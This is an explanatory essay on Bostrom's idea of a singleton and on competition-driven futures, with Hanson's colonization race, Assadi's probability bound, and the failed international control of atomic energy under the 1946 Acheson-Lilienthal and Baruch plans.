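# Singleton scenarios: one value system in control, and the role of technological level

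## What a singleton is, and the three things that can vary

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and brought it into discussions of humanity's long-term future in the late 1990s. A singleton could be an elected world government, a global tyranny, or an artificial intelligence (AI) that nobody can overrule. The present world is multipolar, meaning that it has several top-level powers, or actors that no other actor can overrule. These are mainly sovereign states.

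In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) attributes two powers to the agency at the top of a singleton. First, it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. A regime that a coup could topple lacks this power. Second, it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A superpower that cannot tax its neighbours or redraw their borders does not meet this condition, even if nobody dares to attack it.

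A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were close enough to interfere with it. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once, however, if they were too far apart to affect one another. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that no single state has ever ruled the whole world, so history offers only partial parallels.

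Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine that is too powerful for anyone to thwart. A superintelligent machine is one whose intellect greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A less obvious example is a human mind that someone copies onto a computer and enhances until it is superintelligent, and that then takes over the world.

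Two further examples have no ruler. In one, every sufficiently advanced individual or culture comes to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom counts the values together with everyone who holds them as an "agency" in his broad sense. The other is a moral code that enforces itself. It requires followers to give other followers preferential treatment, so the more people adopt it, the more an outsider loses by staying out. If monitoring is good enough, everyone else eventually joins out of self-interest. The result is a singleton only if the code is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the world, which a universal rule of politeness, for example, would not be.

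For Bostrom, all of these share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each actor, pursuing its own interest, helps to bring about a result that is worse for everybody. An Effective Altruism Forum entry created by a contributor named Pablo gives a slightly different requirement, that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. Both versions leave borderline cases. Assadi, who treats world government and strong coordination between states as separate possibilities, is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. A worldwide confederation of that kind would be just as hard to classify.

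The term also doesn't imply that a singleton is good for the people living under it. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues point out in *Singleton*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, that a singleton need not support a civilization and might obliterate the existing one when it comes to power.

### One agency, one value system, few hands

Three things can vary separately: whether one agency has the final say, whether it acts on one value system (a set of goals and principles by which an agent or institution ranks outcomes), and whether few people hold the power. The word "singleton" easily suggests a tyrant with a plan, which combines all three.

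A democratic world republic has one decision-making agency, because its parliament and courts have final authority everywhere and no province or army can defy them. But power rests with billions of voters of every creed. The law is a compromise that perhaps no citizen would have written, and the next election may change it.

The republic may not even have a consistent ranking of outcomes. Suppose three equal blocs of voters face three policies. The first bloc prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Two of the three blocs then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle. (The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.) Such a republic still has a single agency at the top, but on this question it has no value system in the strict sense. If this happened often, the republic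 would also be hard to describe as a coherent agent. A constitution that fixes certain principles, or the order in which questions come to a vote, could reduce the problem.

These features can also occur separately in other ways. Where all cultures have converged on the same values, there is one value system, but any number of people or groups may hold power. (The values have to favour the same state of the world. Two kings who each want Milan for himself share a goal in one sense, but they will fight over it.) A few actors can also hold most of the power without forming a singleton. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), counts nine states with nuclear weapons, and none can simply command the others. A world dictatorship comes closest to having all three features at once. Even there, a successor may want different things from the founder. This is one form of value drift, the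 unintended change over time in the values an agent or institution acts on.

In an early mailing-list post, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom wrote that the hypothesis of a coming singleton does not specify the singleton's purpose, and that one could imagine many global goals for it. His example was letting humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion. A singleton with that goal would have one value system in control but would allow many others under it.

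A singleton could also permit a good deal of conflict. When another participant on the list took the idea to imply a world without competition, Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, replied that a singleton faces no *external* competition but could choose a "tooth-and-claw ecology" internally. His 2005 paper describes gentler versions. A singleton might contain an enormous variety of independent agents, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine might guarantee security and a few other background conditions, and otherwise interfere so little that its inhabitants would hardly notice it in daily life.

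### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. In 2005, Bostrom called it an open question but, for several reasons, thought it more likely true than not.

The first argument for the singleton hypothesis is a historical trend. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, which have since formed regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continued to its end, it would produce a single unit. Assadi finds a similar pattern in biology, from single cells to multicellular organisms to social animals, but counters both patterns by observing that all history so far, human and pre-human, has involved many competing entities. The trend shows that units grow, but not that the last few merge, which the hypothesis requires.

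Technology gives a second reason. Bostrom expected better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI to make a singleton easier to form, though he expected cryptography to make some kinds harder, especially those that depend on strong central control. A breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things with atomic precision) might also give one agency a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

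He also thought that support for a singleton might grow as global dangers became more visible, and that a catastrophe could speed this up, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. This looks like the weakest of his reasons, and much of the evidence against it comes from his own later work. In 2019 Bostrom pointed out that decades of effort had produced only limited disarmament, even though both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat. He also saw a much faster and more robust trend towards states monitoring their own citizens than towards effective global governance. Fear may be enough to found an institution, but neither the League nor the United Nations ever became able to overrule a great power that refused to obey.

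The last consideration is that a singleton, once formed, might remain stable forever if its security technology could stop internal challengers from emerging. This matters because the hypothesis is that a singleton will eventually form. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of one forming is 1 per cent in each century. The chance that none has formed after 100 centuries is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent; after 500 centuries it is below 1 per cent. If singletons never dissolve, the world ends up in one and stays there. If they form with a chance of *p* per century and dissolve with a chance of *q* per century, then in the long run the world spends a share *p*/(*p* + *q*) of its time under a singleton, which is half when the two chances are equal.

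The calculation assumes that *p* is constant, but *p* could fall towards zero if people settled space as independent colonies before anyone had unified them. How long a singleton would last is also uncertain. Assadi notes that a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life.

### What a singleton would gain and lose

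Whether a singleton is likely is a separate question from whether anyone should want one, and Bostrom says plainly that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The advantages he lists are all problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve:

- It could avoid arms races, which are costly even when they don't end in war and which future weapons could make fatal.
- It could avoid a race to colonize space that burns up the resources the racers are competing for.
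- It could avoid extreme inequality, where one state, group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else.
- It could steer away from evolutionary paths on which competition slowly produces a world that nobody wants, by changing which traits and practices succeed.

On the third item, Bostrom acknowledges that whoever gained such a lead might use it to form a singleton, but he argues that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more equitably.

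Bostrom weighs these benefits against the danger of a bad singleton. When a state goes bad, the rest of the world limits the damage. Rivals overtake or invade a country with a ruinous economic system, its people emigrate, foreign inventions filter in, and more flourishing societies give reformers a model. A bad singleton would have none of these protections, although a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself as insurance. Bostrom also lists the burden of extra layers of bureaucracy and the danger of creating a singleton, especially if one group tried to use force to unify a world whose other powers could fight back. In 2019 he added that a small interest group or a pernicious ideology might capture a world government and permanently prevent the experiments that could reveal a better way.

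Most items on both lists follow from the absence of rivals. Rivals cause arms races, but they also rescue the subjects of a failed state.

### The argument about cooperation

If rivals matter that much, then removing them ought to change the value of cooperation, by which is meant actors with different goals adjusting their conduct so that each does better than it would by acting alone. The argument runs like this:

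1. Cooperation matters because independent powers can harm one another or thwart one another's plans.
2. A singleton has no rivals that can harm it or thwart its plans.
3. Therefore, once a singleton exists, how things turn out depends mainly on its values and its competence, and much less on cooperation.

Arms control shows the appeal of the first premise. Bostrom imagines a weapon that gives every state a strong incentive to strike first, even though all of them would be better off if none did. He thinks states would plausibly fail to solve this problem on their own, since they have failed at easier ones. He calls the solution "trivial" under effective global governance, which could prohibit every state from using the weapon destructively and carry out inspections. One decision would replace years of bargaining between governments, and the outcome would depend on whether the agency making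 it has good aims and can carry them out.

The second premise is true by definition, so any real dispute has to be about the first premise or the step to the conclusion. The first premise gives only one reason for cooperating. People also cooperate because others know things they don't, or can make things they can't, and some people think fair dealing is worth something whether or not the other side can retaliate. The word "mainly" in the conclusion also deserves scrutiny. A singleton might still be unlucky, and "competence" covers everything that has to go right between a decision at the top and its effects.

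The argument is strongest for cooperation between top-level powers, because only one remains after unification. It doesn't apply to the period before unification, when several powers exist and their dealings may determine which singleton forms and what values it has.

A singleton still needs cooperation among its members. A world republic consists almost entirely of such cooperation, and a dictator needs officials who obey. By definition, subordinates cannot overthrow the agency at the top, but they may still lie to it or work poorly. Bostrom also warns that a world government could drift from the public interest or become rigidly bureaucratic.

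There may also be agents beyond the singleton's reach. If two civilizations from different planets come within range of each other, neither was fully supreme, and the problems of a multipolar world start again. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with observing that these problems would recur at every such encounter. Civilizations that can never affect one another cannot cooperate in the ordinary sense, though some decision theorists argue that an agent can still have reason to act as it would want similar agents elsewhere to act.

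How much of the argument survives depends on the case.

### Technology as a separate variable

Singletons could differ in how technologically advanced they are. A society's technological level is what it can make and do. What people know how to do can differ from what they have in use and from what the authorities permit. For example, the physics of nuclear power is in textbooks everywhere, yet many countries, as Assadi remarks, restrict civilian nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. A country that forbids a useful technique is normally at a disadvantage to competitors that allow it. A singleton has no competitors, so it could forbid the technique everywhere for as long as it liked. The highest technological level is technological maturity, which a civilization reaches when it has developed nearly all the useful technologies that physics allows.

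In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom described humanity's position with three coordinates: technology, coordination, and insight into how to use its capabilities well. The ideal might be to end up far along all three, but a step along any one of them is not necessarily an improvement, because some routes to the ideal may pass through disaster.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes one region to avoid, with a lot of technology and too little coordination. The hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left its present condition of limited policing, limited global governance and widely varying motives.

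A singleton is far along the coordination axis but could be anywhere on the other two. Its technology may be primitive or mature, and it may be wise or foolish. None of the three axes measures its values, so a singleton could be highly coordinated, technologically mature and well informed about the consequences of its acts, and still want something terrible.

However, the axes are not fully independent. Assadi argues that for most of their history human beings lacked the technical means to set up a world government that could deal with such problems, so coordination on that scale needs some minimum of technology. The axes also overlap if "technology" is used in its broadest sense, as in Bostrom's 2019 paper, to include institutional designs, ideologies and scientific ideas. The online essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that better coordination and insight then count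 as discoveries too. The essay assumes that a civilization that made every possible discovery at once would be safe, so the danger lies in making them in the wrong order. A narrower sense of "technology", which covers tools and techniques but not institutions, is more useful for comparing regimes. Otherwise a change in who governs would count as a change in technology, and we couldn't ask whether the two vary separately.

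A singleton's starting capabilities may matter less than one would think. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a chapter of which *Superintelligence 8* summarizes, Bostrom defines a "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and savvy about existential risks, and "singleton" means internally coordinated and without opponents. He thinks the threshold is low and that current human intelligence is already enough to pass it. If civilization colonized space, it could perform at least about 10^85 computational operations, which he equates with 10^58 human lives run as computer emulations.

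That supports the argument about cooperation, up to a point. A singleton has no opponents, so if it is patient it can invent later what it lacks now. But the word "wise" already assumes a great deal of the competence on which, according to the argument's conclusion, everything depends. A singleton that was secure but not wise might stay at its current level of technology, or ban the research needed to advance.

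### Four questions for any case

Four questions bring these distinctions to bear on a particular regime, real or imagined.

1. **Who decides, and by what values?** The answer has to say separately whether there is one agency, whether it acts on one value system, and how many people share the power.
2. **What does cooperation do before control is unified?** Rival powers may bargain over the terms of unification, join forces to prevent it, or have no say in it.
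3. **What does cooperation do afterwards?** This covers dealings between the ruling agency and its subjects, among the subjects themselves, and with anyone still out of reach.
4. **What technology does the arrangement need, and what does it permit?** A regime may depend on techniques that it denies to everyone else, and it may let its people know how to do a thing that it forbids them to do.

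## A world with no singleton, shaped by competition

If power stays divided and the powers fail to cooperate, nobody decides how the world as a whole develops. Each actor follows its own values, and the outcome depends on which actors grow, spread and win their fights. Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, meaning one in which competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

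The definition excludes some futures that it might seem to cover. If the dominant powers could have agreed on a compromise in advance, Assadi counts it as chosen, even if it leaves everyone partly dissatisfied. He also excludes competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election. An evolutionary future need not be bad. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explains that the test is whether people would have chosen it beforehand. The people living in it will probably find it reasonable, since most arrangements work better when the people in them want them.

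### The spread of farming

Assadi's historical example is the replacement of foraging by farming. Farming yields more food per acre than foraging, so farming societies could support larger populations. As those populations grew and fought foragers for land, the farmers tended to win. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced.

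The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. A band could refuse to farm, but it couldn't stop its neighbours from farming, and Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across a continent.

The evidence for this account is indirect. As Assadi says in the interview, no early farmer left memoirs saying he would rather have kept foraging. Poorer health doesn't show what people would have preferred either, and Assadi allows that farming might have been the better life. These doubts don't undermine his claim that farming spread because farmers won land, since they could have done so whether or not they lived well.

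### The race for unclaimed stars

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) applies similar reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He imagines nearly empty space dotted with "oases", such as stars. A colonist sends a "seed", a vessel able to start a colony, to an oasis, and the colony grows and launches seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists differ in their values and can act on them. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first gets them.

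The speed of a line of colonists is the distance of one hop divided by the time from one landing to the next, including the years spent building new seeds. In an invented example, one line grows for 100 years at each star and then travels 10 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, so it advances 10 light-years every 120 years. A second line also spends some of its output on music and gardens, so it needs 110 years to build the same seeds and advances 10 light-years every 130 years. After 120,000 years the first line has covered 10,000 light-years and the second about 9,230. Long before that, the second line has begun to find that stars it meant to settle are already occupied.

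Selection then acts on the first line as well. Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* the number it must launch for an average of one to survive the trip. Each colony has an average of *N*/*A* successors. If *N*/*A* were greater than 1 at the front, colonists there could give up the surplus to go faster, by launching a little earlier with fewer seeds or by aiming a little farther and losing more on the way. Either change would put them ahead of the old front. The front is therefore stable only when *N*/*A* equals 1 and no other strategy would go faster without dying out. A colony there might launch a trillion seeds, but on average only one would found a new colony.

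Over generations, colonists who want anything other than expansion thus drop out of the front. Those who fall behind through bad luck still have their ancestors' preferences, so they try to catch up instead of building something lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a later, non-technical version, compares life at the front to that of wild animals and of most human beings who have lived at subsistence. The colonists would have few luxuries, but Hanson thinks they could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives.

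Cooperation could prevent this race only if it came early enough. While the economy around the Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, the authorities there can overrun a breakaway colony by sending later, richer and better-equipped expeditions. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, that advantage disappears, and the speed of light keeps the centre from catching those who have left. In the extreme case Hanson describes, success would take a strong central government that held all colonists to nearly one standard personality for a million years, with each colonist also policing neighbours, descendants and future selves. This arrangement would be a singleton with one value system, and colonization would be slow if the standard personality wanted it to be.

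Hanson has limited confidence in the scenario, giving at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. His assumption about the length of the hops matters a great deal, because short hops mean many generations of colonies for selection to work on. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe fast, contrasts this with long-range colonization, which involves few generations, so internal competition might lead to different strategies.

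### What competition could do to minds

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers what competition might select for in minds. He argues against the "Panglossian" view that evolution's past success gives good grounds to expect it to continue, partly because the record is misleading. If life had died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success.

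Bostrom offers two scenarios. In the first, the Mindless Outsourcers, people learn to copy human minds onto computers. Some of these "uploads" make many copies of themselves, and engineers learn to separate individual mental abilities and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload can then buy arithmetic from a specialist module, and later hire modules for language and for decisions about its own life. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, which creates pressure to standardize. More efficient competitors displace uploads that prefer to do their own thinking. The economy may end up full of intricate, highly intelligent structures, none of which is conscious. Bostrom calls this, in a sense, an uninhabited society. He concedes that the most efficient grouping of abilities might be roughly a human mind, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it.

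In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, beings are still conscious but lack most of what makes consciousness worth having. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped human ancestors survive and reproduce. But in a different economy, the fittest worker might be one who does nothing but drab, repetitive work at high intensity.

Bostrom is sceptical that play and art would survive as advertisements of fitness, as the peacock's tail has. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, but uploads would reproduce by copying themselves. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly might certify its qualities more efficiently than the mind could demonstrate them by writing a poem. Some extravagant displays are also worth little in themselves. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth.

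Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and interests of this kind "eudaemonic". Competitors might take these agents' resources until they died out, or the agents might survive without falling in number while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. He regards even the milder outcome as a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

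### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent this

One way to protect eudaemonic agents would be to stop their competitors from appearing. Error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible, but new kinds of agent also come from learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules. Preventing all of that might require a completely static society. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves.

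Bostrom therefore prefers to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, which would still allow outsourcing where it brings the greatest returns. He gives three reasons why a free market would not preserve eudaemonic minds by itself. First, powerful competitors might rob eudaemonic agents or lobby for laws that favour themselves. Second, eudaemonic agents might change their preferences or have offspring with different ones. Third, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people may all want it to continue into the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution makes a negligible difference.

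The last step is the argument for a singleton. A state that taxes its most productive activities produces less than it could. If it has rivals, those without such a policy outgrow it, and the selection that the policy was meant to prevent among individuals happens among states instead. A state that foresaw this might abandon the policy before a rival overtook it. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can accept the lower output for as long as it likes. Hanson (2003) claimed just as categorically, in a mailing-list post, that without unified control over the universe, nobody takes over evolution on the long timescale.

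Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that either scenario is the default course of events. He adds that even if one were, that wouldn't settle which policies to promote now, given the dangers of a bad singleton.

### Three ways out and a lower bound

Assadi thinks that any one of three conditions could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

The first is a world government, which could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants in the long run. It might form by consent, although present global institutions cannot use force against states that defy them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can do little more than refuse nuclear assistance to a country it believes is building a bomb. A world government might also form by conquest if one country's economy grew much faster than the others. The Industrial Revolution took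 Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and Assadi notes that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95.

Strong multilateral coordination is another possibility. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots, moved along one spot each day, and monitored and enforced the rules themselves. States also succeeded, without a world government, in their campaign against the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both examples are encouraging, but Alanya's fishers could easily see what the others were doing. Great powers often can't, and an agreement can fail because the parties have private information or because they struggle to make binding promises.

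The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the sea protected the foragers there from farmers. In the distant future, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies too far apart to affect one another.

Some of the disagreement with Bostrom is about words. His singleton can be a stable alliance or a self-enforcing moral code, so he would count some cases of Assadi's multilateral coordination as singletons. A defensive advantage is a real exception because it keeps power divided. But in the 2008 version of Hanson's model, conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than it is worth, and the race still happens because the racers want places that nobody holds yet. The advantage would therefore have to extend beyond existing homes,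 since defending those doesn't give their owners a say in what happens to the rest of the universe.

From the three conditions Assadi derives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a world government is 0.5, the chance of strong coordination without one is 0.4, and the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither is 0.3. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. These probabilities are conditional on humanity surviving and no uncontrolled AI seizing power first. If there were a 20 per cent chance that at least one of these conditions fails, the bound would fall to 0.21 × 0.8, or about 0.17.

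Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. To get the bound below 1 per cent, one has to be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one condition will hold. One doesn't have to be nearly certain of any particular condition, since a 79 per cent chance at each step is enough.

The bound depends on an evolutionary future being inevitable when all three conditions are absent. If it were only 50 per cent likely in that situation, the illustrative 0.21 would shrink to 0.105. The true probability could still be higher, because a world government might also fail to use its power or might not last, but the product would no longer be a guaranteed minimum.

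### Technological change and the time that selection needs

The present world seems to count against the assumption. It has no world government, no general coordination and no perfect defence, yet many practices that look like competitive handicaps survive. Assadi attributes this to technology changing too fast for selection to keep up. A practice that is an advantage at one level of technology may be useless at the next, so it doesn't have time to take over.

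Selection can take thousands of years to spread a practice through a population. Suppose that groups with a certain practice grow 1 per cent more per generation than groups without it. Their share of the population needs roughly 920 generations to rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. At 25 years per generation, that is about 23,000 years, whereas the Industrial Revolution began only about ten generations ago. If new inventions change which practice has the advantage every few generations, no practice takes over. One could take over if technology stagnated or if reproduction became much faster. Bostrom thinks that a population of uploads might double in days or less, and 920 generations of one day each take about two and a half years.

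In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi gives a general reason to expect stagnation eventually. The laws of nature are fixed, so most kinds of task probably have a best method, and improvements become smaller as people approach it. Economic growth would then slow. If population kept growing, income per head could fall back to subsistence, leaving people little to spare beyond survival.

Settling space wouldn't remove the problem. Bostrom points out that even if civilization expanded in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of time, whereas an unchecked population grows exponentially. After 1,000 years of such expansion, one more year would enlarge the settled volume by about 0.3 per cent, while a population that doubled every year would grow by 100 per cent.

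It is less clear whether population would keep growing. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and Bostrom takes this to mean that human preferences haven't yet adapted to modern conditions. If those conditions lasted long enough, preferences like those of the Hutterites might spread. The Hutterites are an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, and their women had nine children on average. Assadi regards the question as open and cites research against the argument from high-fertility groups. The argument is easier to make for uploads, since a few who were willing to copy themselves would be enough to keep the population growing.

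Competition can shape a divided world at very different levels of technology. It did so among people with stone tools, and Hanson describes it doing so at technological maturity. In such a world, no single power can easily maintain a ban on a useful technique. Competitive pressure may even be greatest when there is nothing left to invent.

### Could values survive the competition?

A serious objection to this is that agents with very different values may compete equally well, because almost any goal that concerns the distant future gives its holder a reason to gather resources first. An agent that wants a galaxy full of happy people can expand just as ruthlessly as one that wants only to multiply, then start creating happy people when there is nothing left to claim. Assadi himself says that a future defensive advantage would make this strategy possible.

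A seed already has to carry equipment and a great deal of information, and a statement of its senders' goals might add very little to that load. If the addition slowed the seed by one part in a billion, then after a billion light-years it would be one light-year behind, which is less than the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can travel, and therefore how far behind the seed could fall.

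Hanson's 2008 chapter supports the objection to some extent. He writes that a line of colonists can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources to people who settle permanently at oases far behind the front. Selection works against this only weakly. Those settlers could then fill the region and hold it against invaders, and Hanson describes their strategies as somewhat arbitrary. Since most of the colonized universe will eventually lie far behind the front, settlers with values that competition did not select for could end up controlling most of it.

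But expanding first and enjoying the results later works only for goals that can wait. People who care about how they live now, or who refuse to strip a star system for fuel, fall behind as long as they keep to those values. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents are mostly like this, since leisure and friendship take up time during the competition. Selection would still favour patient agents, even if it made no difference what they were waiting for.

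The strategy also depends on descendants keeping the founders' goals. An agent that wants its successors to share its exact values has to check that they do, while an agent that only wants many successors can skip the checks. In the earlier example, a fast line that spent an extra year checking at every stop would advance 10 light-years every 121 years instead of 120. After 120,000 years it would be about 80 light-years behind. If it skipped the checks, its values might drift over a thousand generations, and the descendants who had the chance to choose might no longer want what the founders wanted. AI that preserved values reliably could make checking much quicker, and longer hops would mean fewer generations in which values could drift.

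Decoupling is therefore most plausible for patient agents who can copy their goals accurately and travel in long hops. Their values could survive even if power stayed divided, so Assadi's assumption of inevitability and Bostrom's claim that only a singleton would suffice both look too strong for these agents.

They would still lose resources to the race. Suppose two equal powers each burn 60 per cent of the resources they reach just to keep up with each other, leaving each with 40 per cent for what it values. If they agreed to go slower and burned 10 per cent, each would have 90 per cent left, more than twice as much. They could do this without merging or adopting the same values, but each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement. If seeds fly at half the speed of light, as in the example above, one launched in breach of the agreement would be halfway to its target before anyone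 there could learn of the launch.

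## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem of trust after the Second World War, but the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. Some Americans wanted to hand the technology to an international authority before other countries developed it, and some wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it couldn't retaliate with atomic bombs. Neither happened before the monopoly ended. The case is a test of whether a technological lead brings control.

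### From the first warnings to the Soviet test

Scientists began to worry about the post-war world before the war ended. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met British Prime Minister Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August. Bohr urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating international control. Churchill thought Bohr had come "very near the edge of mortal crimes" by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

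After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, physicists from the American bomb project formed a political movement. About thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby politicians and explain atomic energy to the public. They wanted international control of the technology, and some of their allies, including Albert Einstein in 1947 and 1948, called for a world government. The State Department dismissed Einstein's idea as naive.

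J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, carried the movement's ideas into official policy. In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee to study international control, led by his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants, including Oppenheimer and their chair, David Lilienthal, who headed a federal power agency. In March, the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would take over every activity from which a country could make a bomb. Their proposal appeared in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

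President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to represent the United States at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their proposal. He presented his version, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), in a speech to the Commission on 14 June.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, counterproposed a treaty outlawing the production and use of atomic weapons. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that week, states would have had to destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any, and pass laws against violations within six. In July, Gromyko added that the UN Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to the N.Z. Press Association's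 *Atomic Energy Control*. Since he also insisted on keeping the great powers' veto in the Council, the Soviet Union could have blocked any sanctions against itself.

The United States and the Soviet Union hardly changed their positions. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the main principles of the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet representative had taken no part in discussing the draft of the Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946). The Soviet abstention amounted to a veto, because the plan couldn't work without the country it was chiefly meant to restrain. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, follows the talks to their suspension in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

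### What the authority would have owned, inspected and punished

Barnard, Oppenheimer and the other consultants started by doubting that inspection would work if countries ran their own uranium mines and promised to use the ore peacefully, because an inspector would have to work out what each mine's owner intended. If no country had the right to mine uranium, any national mine would be proof of a violation.

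Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority would therefore have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and done all the mining itself. It would also have owned the refineries, the stockpiles, and the plants that make fissionable material (the forms of uranium and plutonium that can go into a bomb), and would have taken over the American plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would have studied atomic explosives so that it would be the first to know if a new material was dangerous. Baruch gave the Authority the exclusive right to do research on explosives, but he left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

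Countries and companies could still have run research reactors, made radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually generated electricity. They would have needed a licence and would have leased their fuel from the Authority. The consultants hoped to "denature" this fuel by adding an isotope that would be hard to remove and would make the fuel useless as an explosive. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical.

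Because the Authority would own everything dangerous, the consultants expected little need for formal inspection. Its geologists would have had a right of access to any region to survey for ore and check for secret mining. Its engineers would have seen what was happening at the plants they ran and at the licensed reactors whose operators they advised.

The consultants gave the Authority almost no means of defending itself. Barnard and colleagues thought that a United Nations guard at its plants could offer little more than token resistance to the host country's army. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have similar ones.

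Baruch also wanted violators punished, and *The Baruch Plan* listed five offences: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material for one, seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed, interfering with the Authority's work, and running a dangerous project without its permission. He left the negotiators to set the penalties in the treaty, and suggested that individuals could also face trial, as at Nuremberg. He warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving little time for debate, and said that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of an offender.

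Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was the wrong thing for Baruch to fight over. If a great power such as the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war whether or not the Charter gave it a veto. A majority vote to punish it wouldn't help them if they were unwilling or unable to fight.

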